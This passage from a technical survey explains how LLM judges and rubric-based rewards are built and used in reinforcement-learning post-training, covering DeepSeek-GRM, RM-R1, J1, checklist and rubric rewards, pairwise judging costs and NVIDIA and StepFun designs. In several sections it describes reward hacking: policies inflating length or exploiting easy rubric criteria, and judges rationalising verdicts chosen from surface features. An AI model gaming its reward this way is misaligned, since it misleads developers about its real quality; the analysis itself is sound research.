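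The meta reward model can also change the winner. If it discarded the judgement that scored the two essays 8 and 6, A would total 13 and B would total 14. The final reward then depends heavily on a scalar model, whose output comes without an explanation. Filtering improved agreement with the benchmarks' labels from 70.6% to 72.0% with eight judgements. But the meta reward model was trained on whether the scores matched a label, so it may keep a bad critique if critiques like it usually come with the right scores.

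### RM-R1 and J1

Other groups developed similar methods at about the same time but organised the judge's reasoning and obtained its labels differently. In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge first classifies a request as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and then compares the responses. For a maths or coding problem, it solves the problem and checks the responses against its own solution. DeepSeek's judge, by contrast, writes principles for every kind of request.

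The RM-R1 judges built from ordinary chat models first imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models, then train with GRPO on a reward of 1 for the labelled verdict and −1 for the other. When Chen, Li and colleagues skipped the imitation stage for a 14-billion-parameter judge, its reasoning grew steadily longer, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. With the imitation stage, the reward rose smoothly. DeepSeek's results suggest that reinforcement learning can work without an imitation stage, but a judge seems to train more reliably if it can already write a reasonable critique.

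Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built training pairs without human preference labels. They had a model alter each of 17,000 real chat requests and then answer the altered version. For example, a request for an essay on closing town centres to cars might become a request for one on closing them to lorries. The answer to the altered request counts as the worse response to the original. Another 5,000 pairs came from maths problems, with wrong solutions as the worse responses.

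This removes the noise of human labelling, but it narrows what the judge can learn. The chat pairs teach it to notice when a response does not fit the request, with less practice in choosing between two essays that both fit. The results are consistent with this concern. J1's training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on comparisons labelled by people.

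J1 also tries to reduce position bias, the tendency of a verdict to change when the responses are swapped. Each training batch contains both orders of a pair, and in one version a correct verdict earns the reward only if the judge is also correct in the other order. For an 8-billion-parameter judge on the pairs with checkable answers, this cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order, from 36.8% to 28.7%.

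Another version of the judge scores each response alone, so the order of the responses cannot affect it. Whitehouse and colleagues have no human scores to train it on, so they use the pair labels. The judge scores the two responses in separate runs, and both runs get a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score. This judge gave both responses the same score on 9.4% of the pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly, while the best pairwise version of the same size was right in both orders on 43.9%. Training a judge this way with only pair labels is useful because training a policy requires a score for each response.

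Small changes to a reward can have less effect than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues gave correct verdicts an extra point when most of the judge's verdicts were correct in both orders. But GRPO compares verdicts on one order at a time. If three out of four verdicts were correct in each order, the bonus would change the rewards from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 2, 2, 2 and 0. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 with or without the bonus.

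The same arithmetic applies to whether a wrong verdict gets a reward of −1 or 0. Whitehouse and colleagues found that negative rewards made J1 slightly worse on most benchmarks. But if their runs used the standard GRPO formula, both schemes give identical advantages, so the difference was probably noise.

### Treating the label as a probability

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, argue that a preference label should not be treated as a correct answer, because it records a relative choice that another person might have made differently. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by predicting how likely each choice is. The paper extends the model to a judge that reasons before scoring.

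Their judge considers each response separately. It writes a short assessment, and a program then reads the probability that it would answer "Yes" to a question such as "Is this response good?" The judge does this four times for each response. Let p₊ be the average probability of "Yes" for the preferred response and p₋ the average for the other. These averages serve as the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model:

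P(preferred response wins) = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. When Feng and colleagues work out the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, it contains the factor

p₋ / (p₊ + p₋).

This factor is the probability the judge assigns to the outcome that contradicts the label. If p₊ is 0.6 and p₋ is 0.2, the factor is 0.25. If the values are swapped, it is 0.75, so the update gives three times as much weight to the pair the judge ranks incorrectly.

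The method also divides credit among the assessments in proportion to the "Yes" probabilities they lead to. If four assessments of the preferred essay lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. Training makes assessments with larger shares more likely. For the rejected essay, the sign is reversed, so training makes the assessments that led to high "Yes" probabilities less likely.

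Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization differs from RM-R1 and J1 mainly in giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest for the judge. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO gets no training signal from such a pair if every sampled verdict is wrong. When Feng and colleagues removed this weighting from the training of a 3-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness fell from 70.5% to 59.1%.

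The full method also beat GRPO training in their experiments, and further training of a published RM-R1 judge did not close the gap. But a pair with the wrong label can look exactly like a bad mistake by the judge, so the weighting may amplify labelling errors. Scalar reward models have the same weakness because their loss contains an equivalent factor. Feng and colleagues make a good case for using the probability model when labels are uncertain, but it is less clear that the method is safer when many labels are wrong.

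### When the verdict is right and the critique is not

A correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning because there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that guesses between two essays is right half the time, while a model that guesses the answer to the integer question in the first section will almost never say 130. If a model guesses three times on one pair in DeepSeek's first stage, there is a 75% chance that it is right once or twice. In that case, the pair passes the filter, and at least one critique that had nothing to do with its verdict enters the training data.

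In an example from *RM-R1*, the critique is partly wrong even though the verdict matches the label. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose the response labelled as better, partly because the other one listed vision loss, which the judge said was not typical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. The judge would still have earned the full reward. Chen, Li and colleagues present this as an example of judgement based on accurate content.

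In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a judge's critiques when only the verdict earns a reward. Their judge writes several criteria, decides which response is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. They compared these decisions with written feedback from people. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised the judge's overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of its decisions on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One explanation is that the judge picked a winner from surface features such as length or style, then wrote decisions on the criteria to support that choice.

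STEP-GRM adds a reward for the judge's decisions on individual criteria. A second model, called a probe, takes the request, the two responses and one criterion as input, and outputs which response is better on that criterion or that they tie. The probe isn't given the judge's overall verdict, so it can't copy it, and its weights stay fixed while the judge trains. Suppose the judge writes four criteria, picks A on all of them and picks A overall. If the probe picks A on two, B on one and a tie on one, the judge receives a reward of 0.5 for its decisions on the criteria. It receives another 1 if the label is also A.

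The method also uses high-quality criteria for each comparison during training. The judge first writes a judgement without seeing them. A program then computes how likely the same judge would have been to write each token if it had seen the criteria, and the update favours the tokens that the criteria make more likely. The finished judge works without the probe or the criteria.

With both additions, accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%. Without the probe's reward, accuracy on the criteria was 56.5%, so supplying good criteria was not enough to make the judge apply them correctly. These results are the most direct evidence so far that training can improve a judge's critiques as well as its verdicts.

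The measurement still depended on a language model, which turned the human feedback into criteria and decisions and then scored the judge against them. The probe has a similar limitation because it learned from a much larger model's judgements. Chen, Zhao and colleagues kept only those whose overall verdict matched the preference label, but some of the decisions the probe learned from may still have been wrong in the same way as the critiques it was meant to correct.

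## Rewards from written criteria

DeepSeek's judge and STEP-GRM write their own criteria, so the standard can change from one judgement to the next. A developer can instead fix the criteria in a list, called a rubric, before the policy writes anything. The judge then marks each criterion, such as "the essay responds to the strongest objection", as met or unmet, instead of deciding whether the essay is good overall.

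Narrow questions can expose mistakes that a general one misses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", one correct and the other a garbled string with fragments of several languages. Qwen2.5-72B gave both translations 100 when asked for a single score out of 100. When it scored them on whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate, complete translation, the correct one got 95.2 and the garbled one got 0.

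### The weighted formula

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for a desired property and negative for a fault. Let g be 1 if the judge finds the property or fault in the response, and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

reward = [Σ w × g (desired properties) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (faults)] / Σ |w| (all criteria).

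A response earns the weight of each desired property it has and each fault it avoids. The reward is the sum of these earned weights divided by the total weight of all criteria, so it stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the essay on closing town centres to cars has three criteria:

- The essay takes a clear position and supports it (weight 5).
- It responds to the strongest objection (weight 3).
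- It presents an invented statistic as fact (weight −2).

An essay that argues clearly, ignores the objection and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The same essay with an invented statistic scores 0.5. An essay that takes no clear position but responds to the objection and invents nothing also scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. The last two essays therefore get the same score, even if the developer doesn't consider them equally good.

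*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts the weight of each fault that is present and divides by the positive weights only. The first essay then scores 5/8 = 0.625, or (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375 with the invented statistic. The gap between these scores grows from 0.2 to 0.25, but for any one rubric the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and scale, so they give the same advantages in standard GRPO.

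The choice does matter if the developer also raises negative scores to zero, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. An essay with neither desired property would score 0 without the invented statistic and −0.25 with it. After the adjustment, both versions score 0, so the reward no longer penalizes invented statistics in the policy's weakest essays.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that replacing the yes-or-no marks with the judge's probability that each criterion is met gives nearly the same result, because confident judgements push these probabilities close to 0 or 1.

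A program can check some criteria, such as a 350-word limit, without a judge, and its result can go into the same sum. If the rubric has only one criterion and a program checks it, the formula reduces to the 0-or-1 reward for a verifiable task.

### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Pitfall criteria were meant to describe avoiding a fault, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by meeting the criterion.

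One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the lower dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response that recommended the wrong dose but met every other criterion would score 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81.

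Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric rewards with scores from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Part of the larger gain may come from the similarity between the training and the test, since HealthBench also uses rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics for each question.

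In a smaller experiment, they trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

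A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring against a reference, but the 0.3-point difference is too small to support that. The best result required a reference answer, so the 32.0% is probably more relevant for essays.

Having a rubric mattered more than its details. In another comparison, the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls didn't change the score, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because models have trouble predicting which faults will matter. Unclear wording could be another reason. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is titled "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", but its text describes a response that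 fails to mention the risk, so a mark of "met" could mean either that the response avoided the fault or that it committed it.

### One score for the whole rubric

Marking each criterion separately and adding up the weights is called explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance of each criterion, and gives the response one overall score. The developer no longer has to choose exact weights, but can't see how much each criterion contributed. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest overall results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, including the 31% gain.

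Later work found a larger difference once answer length was taken into account. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, compares the two methods after 200 training steps. Explicit aggregation led to a higher score on the difficult part of HealthBench, 56.2 against 50.5, but made the final answers about twice as long. After adjusting for length, its score was 3.8, against 31.9 for the other method. The report's explanation is that an explicit sum rises with every extra criterion met, whereas a judge giving one score may stop raising it once further additions no longer change its overall assessment.

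*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares ways of turning the same criteria into a reward. Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, and another language model then graded its answers against criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training with a weighted sum, and 36.7 after training with a single score for the whole rubric. When response length was limited during training with the sum, the score rose only to 27.1, so length was not the main cause of the drop. With a sum, points from easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters most, as in the bicarbonate example.

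Implicit aggregation did not solve the problem, since the policy still ended well below the untrained model. In science, it recovered little of the loss. In writing, the corresponding score rose by 16 points even with a weighted sum, so there was no loss to recover. The paper does not explain why, but the medical result can't be assumed to hold for essays.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from changing a rubric's weights or aggregation when the rubric was used only for evaluation. This is compatible with the training results because a policy in training can learn which criteria are easiest to satisfy, whereas the responses in an evaluation already exist.

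A developer can also keep separate marks but limit how much meeting one criterion can make up for failing another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward falls to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, so the answer with the wrong bicarbonate dose would get 0 instead of 0.81. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Grouping the original medical criteria this way raised the score from 26.0 to 34.9.

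Strict conditions can leave the policy with less to learn from. In a version that merged all the criteria into a single set, the responses in about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards, even if some were much closer to meeting the criteria than others.

### Checklist feedback

Viswanathan and colleagues used yes-or-no checklists as rubrics for 130,000 real chat requests. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, four small models first respond to each request. Qwen2.5-72B then reads these responses, lists the ways a response could fail and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. Responses of varying quality help because a checklist written from the request alone may mostly repeat it.

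The same large model scores a response from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and a program averages the scores. If an item can be checked exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, the model also writes a program to check it, and the item's score is the average of that program's result and the model's own score. The item scores are then combined, weighted by importance.

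Viswanathan and colleagues used these scores to select and label preference pairs, not directly as rewards. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each request, and they kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item. They then trained the policy with DPO to prefer the response with the higher total. The results may therefore not carry over to a policy trained directly on the checklist scores with GRPO.

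They also trained policies on preferences from the same judge without a checklist and from Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model. In the table, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows specific instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test more general requests.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
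| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The judge gave better results with a checklist than without one on all five tests, which is good evidence that the checklist made its preferences more useful. The results support the broader claim in the paper's title only for specific instructions. Skywork did better than the checklist on both general tests, and its lead on AlpacaEval remained after adjusting for length (41.5 to 37.1). An essay request with few explicit constraints is probably closer to the general tests.

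Checklists also take a lot of computation. Scoring the responses took about four days on a machine with eight H100 processors, though using five samples instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit. The judge can also mark every criterion in a single call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out random criteria during training to make the rubric harder to game.

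### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write criteria that draw on knowledge a judge lacks. OpenAI created HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. In *RubricRAG* (2026), human-written rubrics were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they were specific to the question. But expert time is costly, and experts who write criteria in advance can't foresee every mistake a policy will make.

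Models can produce criteria on a much larger scale. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 110,000 requests with model-written rubrics, which average more than 30 criteria for writing requests. Several models first draft criteria while looking at a sample response, which keeps the criteria relevant to the task. The next step merges these drafts, because each model overlooks different things. Finally, a model studies two strong responses and adds harder criteria, so that very good responses don't all get full marks. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle an unusual input efficiently?"

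Each step improved the resulting policy, and together they raised its HealthBench score from 60.9 to 66.2. But merging can't supply what all the models miss. Rezaei and colleagues found that human-written rubrics worked clearly better when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on everyday requests. The trained model's win rate, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 62.2% with human-written rubrics, 52.8% with rubrics by o3-mini and 51.3% when o3-mini scored responses without a rubric. The model-written rubrics were hardly better than none. This fits *Rubrics as Rewards*, where model-written rubrics matched physicians' only when the models had reference answers.

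Rubrics from any source tend to list more things a response should contain than things it should avoid. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues that this is because the ways an answer can go wrong are much harder to list than the content it needs. Li and colleagues dropped negative criteria because including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. The decision makes sense given that result, but it leaves faults unpenalised, which a policy can learn to exploit.

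Rezaei and colleagues tried to fill such gaps during training. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and its only criterion is that the response should mention that limewater turns milky. Two responses meet this criterion and get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

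OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of responses to each request before each update. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version or the starting model. The o3-mini model looks for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the rubric, and the judge scores the policy's responses against the longer list.

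Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, but the rubric contains only some of them. The difference between the ideal update and the actual one is at most

√(E[‖∇ log π‖²]) × Σ |w| (missing criteria),

where π is the probability the policy gives a response and ∇ log π measures how that probability responds to changes in the policy's parameters. E is the average over responses. Adding a missing criterion reduces the sum and therefore lowers the limit. But the proof covers only criteria that belong to the true reward, so it offers no protection if o3-mini adds a bad one.

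The new criteria raised the win rate from 62.2% to 68.2%. On AlpacaEval the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-adjusted figure rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Human-written rubrics alone had not improved on the starting model's length-adjusted 28.2%, so much of the apparent gain on that test came from longer responses. Comparisons also can't reveal a fault that every response shares. For example, if both essays in each pair contain invented statistics, comparing them won't suggest a criterion against inventing statistics.

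### Rubrics or an overall grade

The main practical argument for rubrics is that a developer can see which criterion a response failed and change that criterion. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a reward model trained on preferences combines all aspects of quality in one label, so changing the standard means collecting new comparisons. Rubrics also seem to make the choice of judge less important. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, the policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% without them. Rubrics raised the score most with the 7-billion-parameter judge.

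A rubric still needs a capable judge. Li and colleagues compared model and human marks on 940 criteria using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.74 for a 30-billion-parameter one, and larger models did little better.

The more basic objection is that an essay's quality depends on how its parts work together. An essay could take a clear position, respond to the best objection, invent nothing and still be tedious. The developer could add a criterion such as "the essay is engaging", but that brings back the broad judgement the rubric was meant to replace. Rubrics are therefore easier to defend where quality depends mostly on including particular facts or following particular instructions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, treats rubrics as a complement to checkable rewards and cites work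 in which a mixture of the two outperformed either alone.

Still, rubrics have worked better for writing than this objection suggests. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two language models compare responses without seeing a rubric. On writing tasks, one never chose the untrained model over the policy trained with a weighted sum, and the other did so 1.4% of the time. On medical questions, they chose the untrained model 65.7% and 93.6% of the time. Human readers also preferred the stories written by Motwani and colleagues' policy, which had trained on written criteria. These comparisons show that criteria can improve writing, but neither included a policy trained on the same judge's overall grade, so they can't show that a rubric works better than an overall grade for essays.

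## Putting the judge in the training loop

A judge has to grade responses throughout training, whether it applies a rubric or gives an overall grade, because each update changes the policy and the next step needs new responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters this way for up to 1,200 steps.

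In each training step, the policy first writes eight responses to each request in a batch. The judge reads each response with its request and grades it from 0 to 9, and a program computes an expected score from the probabilities of the ten grades. Suppose eight essays on closing town centres to cars get expected scores of 4.2, 5.1, 5.6, 6.0, 6.0, 6.4, 6.9 and 7.8. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is about 1.03, so GRPO gives the lowest-scoring essay an advantage of −1.75, the highest-scoring one +1.75 and the two in the middle zero.

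At the end of each step, the researchers divided the batch into four parts and updated the policy toward the better essays after each part. By the fourth update, the policy differs slightly from the model that wrote the responses, and GRPO's clipping rule limits the effect of this mismatch. The policy then writes eight responses to each request in the next batch, and the judge evaluates them.

### Three ways to score a group

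The judge in this example gives each essay a separate score. It could instead compare each essay with one fixed reference essay, and the reward would be the probability that the new essay wins. A third option is to compare every pair of essays in the group. The reward is then the share of comparisons won:

reward = number of other responses beaten / (G − 1),

where G is the size of the group. In a group of eight, an essay that beats five others gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

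If the judge ranks the eight essays consistently, their rewards are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and their advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53 in equal steps. The two essays that tied at 6 now get advantages of −0.22 and +0.22, because the judge has to pick a winner even if the essays are equally good. The best essay's advantage falls from 1.75 to 1.53, because counting wins ignores how far ahead it was.

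*MatrixReward* (2026) avoids some of these forced choices. Its judge compares two responses on every criterion in a rubric and can declare a tie on any of them. One call covers the whole rubric, so longer rubrics don't require more calls.

Shares of wins also can't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison without a tie produces exactly one win, so the group's average reward stays at one half throughout training. The Meta and Yale paper gives the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean. To track progress, the researchers compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's on separate requests.

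### Position bias and outdated references

Position bias affects these arrangements differently. Suppose a judge favours whichever essay it sees first, compares every pair in a group of eight once, and always sees the earlier essay in the group first. The first essay then benefits in all seven of its comparisons and the eighth in none. The order in which the policy wrote the essays is unrelated to their quality, so over many groups the bias mostly adds noise. Judging each pair in both orders reduces the noise but doubles the number of comparisons.

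When every response is compared with the same reference, and the reference stays in the same position, position bias affects every response in a similar way. GRPO removes much of this effect when it subtracts the group's mean reward. But if the judge favours one position so strongly that nearly every response wins, or nearly every one loses, the rewards contain little information about which response is best.

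The same thing happens when the policy becomes much better than the reference. Suppose the reference essay scores 6 and the chance of beating it follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores above as r. The worst of the eight essays wins with probability 0.14 and the best with 0.86. If training raises every essay's score by four points, those probabilities become 0.90 and 0.997, even though the score differences between the essays haven't changed.

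GRPO rescales these small differences, but it can't restore their original pattern. The best essay's advantage falls from 1.68 to 0.87, while the worst essay's is now −2.43. The policy therefore learns mainly to avoid its worst essays and gets less guidance about its best ones. Rescaling also amplifies any noise in the judge's probabilities. If the judge outputs only win or lose, all eight essays probably win and the policy learns nothing from the group.

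A developer can replace the reference with a stronger one during training. Starting with a very strong reference doesn't fully solve the problem, because a weak policy would lose nearly every comparison, which gives as little training signal as winning nearly every one. Comparing every pair of the policy's own responses avoids this, since the standard rises as the policy improves.

### What judging costs

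Comparing every pair requires G(G − 1)/2 judgements, or twice as many for both orders.

| Arrangement | Judgements for 8 responses | Judgements for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 16 |
| Comparison with a fixed reference | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 240 |

Even scoring each response separately can take a lot of computing time. The Meta and Yale researchers used four machines with eight GPUs each to train a policy and another four machines to run the reasoning judge, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Training with a pairwise judge on the same computing resources took roughly six times as long, which is consistent with the table, where pairwise judging requires 3.5 to 7 times as many judgements. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take about a month. The researchers did not attempt larger experiments with pairwise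 judges.

The length of each judgement also matters. One of their 8-billion-parameter judges averaged about 980 tokens of reasoning per response, while a version trained to keep its reasoning short averaged 43. Scoring eight responses with the first judge therefore takes about 7,900 tokens. If the second judge's comparisons were as short as its scores, it could compare all 28 pairs of those responses in about 1,200.

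A judge doesn't always slow training down much. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training step for a 3-billion-parameter policy took 121.6 seconds with random rewards, which need no judge, 128.9 seconds when GPT-4o-mini marked each response against a checklist, and 131.6 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. But GPT-4o-mini runs on OpenAI's computers, so the timing leaves out most of the judge's computation, which the developer pays for by the token.

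Jiang and colleagues also removed the judge from the training loop. Before training, a language model extracts keywords from reference answers and writes small programs that check properties such as length and formatting. The rewards come from these checks, and each training step takes 122.4 seconds. This is much faster, but it depends on good reference answers and can't assess an essay's argument.

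### Step 3.5 Flash

The Chinese developer StepFun describes a fixed-reference system in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report on a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token. For requests without a checkable answer, a reasoning judge compares each response with a reference. In each round of training, the policy writes eight responses to each of 512 such requests, so the judge makes 4,096 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of responses to the same request would take 14,336.

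The judge scores its confidence that the response wins, and a program converts that score into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which becomes the reward. StepFun does not give the exact conversion, but it trains the judge with a log-sigmoid loss like that of a scalar reward model, so the score may work like the difference between two scalar rewards. A score of 1 would then become a win rate of 73%.

The system also lowers the confidence score to control length. For example, a penalty of 0.5 would lower a long response's win rate from 73% to 62%. A response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language gets a reward of zero, regardless of the comparison.

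Like PPO, StepFun's algorithm uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. So if the policy began to beat the reference nearly every time, the small differences between win rates would probably lead to smaller updates instead of amplified noise.

StepFun built the judge by fine-tuning its own model on judging prompts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on human-style preference pairs. A second verifier, MetaRM, checks the judge's reasoning and reduces its reward when the judge reaches the right preference through flawed logic. For example, it would penalise a judge for picking the better medical answer because of a false claim about sickle-cell disease. DeepSeek's meta reward model, by contrast, only filters finished judgements.

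In a test of 200 training steps, an internal model scored 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark when the judge used MetaRM than when it didn't. The consistency is encouraging, but the gains are small and StepFun gives few details of the test. Both judges in the test were generative, so the result doesn't show that either is better than a scalar reward model.

StepFun uses a different judge for research reports. It marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partially satisfied" mark often disagreed with experts' preferences, so StepFun converts the three marks into two reward values. It says this made training converge faster.

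### NVIDIA's changing design

The chip company NVIDIA has also published details of its training, and its choice of comparisons has changed several times. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its training reward is

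reward = −10 × (format error) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|.

If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that answers 4, 3 and 3 gets a reward of −2. DeepSeek-GRM-27B learned only which response should score higher, but this judge also learns how large the difference should be.

The policy writes 16 responses to each request. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, which NVIDIA considered too much computation. It arranged the responses in a ring instead, and the judge compares each response with the next and the sixteenth with the first, making 16 comparisons. Each response appears in two comparisons, first in one and second in the other, which reduces position bias. Its reward is the average of its two scores. The drawback is that a response's reward may depend on which two others it was compared with.

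When the two scores in a comparison tie, NVIDIA uses the ranking to separate them, adding 3.5 minus the ranking to the first score and subtracting the same amount from the second. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5. This can produce odd results, because a tied pair can end up three points apart while a pair that scored 4 and 3 stays one point apart.

During training, the policy's outputs quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, even though the judge sees only the answer. NVIDIA added a bonus for outputs shorter than others in the group, and another for the shortest output if its quality score was in roughly the top fifth. This cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

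*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to comparing every pair to get better training signals. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) switched to a fixed reference, written by Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. It averages the judge's scores on separate criteria instead of using an overall score. NVIDIA also penalised the judge for long reasoning while training it, which made policy training substantially faster. Three designs in less than a year suggest that developers have not settled on the best trade-off between compute and accuracy.

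StepFun and NVIDIA release their models' weights. Their reports don't show what closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, including which judges they use, what they compare responses with and how much of their training budget they spend on judging.

### When the policy judges itself

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping scalar reward models in this stage of training and using the policy itself as the judge. The same network writes responses and grades them using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. Its account of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge, so it is evidence that a major developer uses self-judging but not that self-judging works better.

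DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different domains. It then had the final model generate responses and trained it to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on those responses. The judge therefore influences the final model only indirectly, through the specialists.

With self-judging, the developer doesn't need to keep a second large model in memory, and the judge can improve as the policy does. But the judge still has to write its judgements, so most of the computation remains. The rewards are also harder to interpret, because the same essay can get a different score at step 500 than at step 1.

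A more serious problem is that the policy and judge share the same weaknesses. If the model favors elaborate analogies, it will both write them and reward them, and this bias won't be visible in the group's scores.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how reliable a policy is as its own judge during training. The policy compared pairs of its own attempts at a programming task, all of which had passed the tests, and decided which had been done better. Every ten steps, the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 on macro F1, which is moderate at best, since perfect agreement scores 1 and random guessing would score about 0.5 if the only verdicts are A and B. Later in training, agreement fell somewhat, although the policy's results on the task kept improving.

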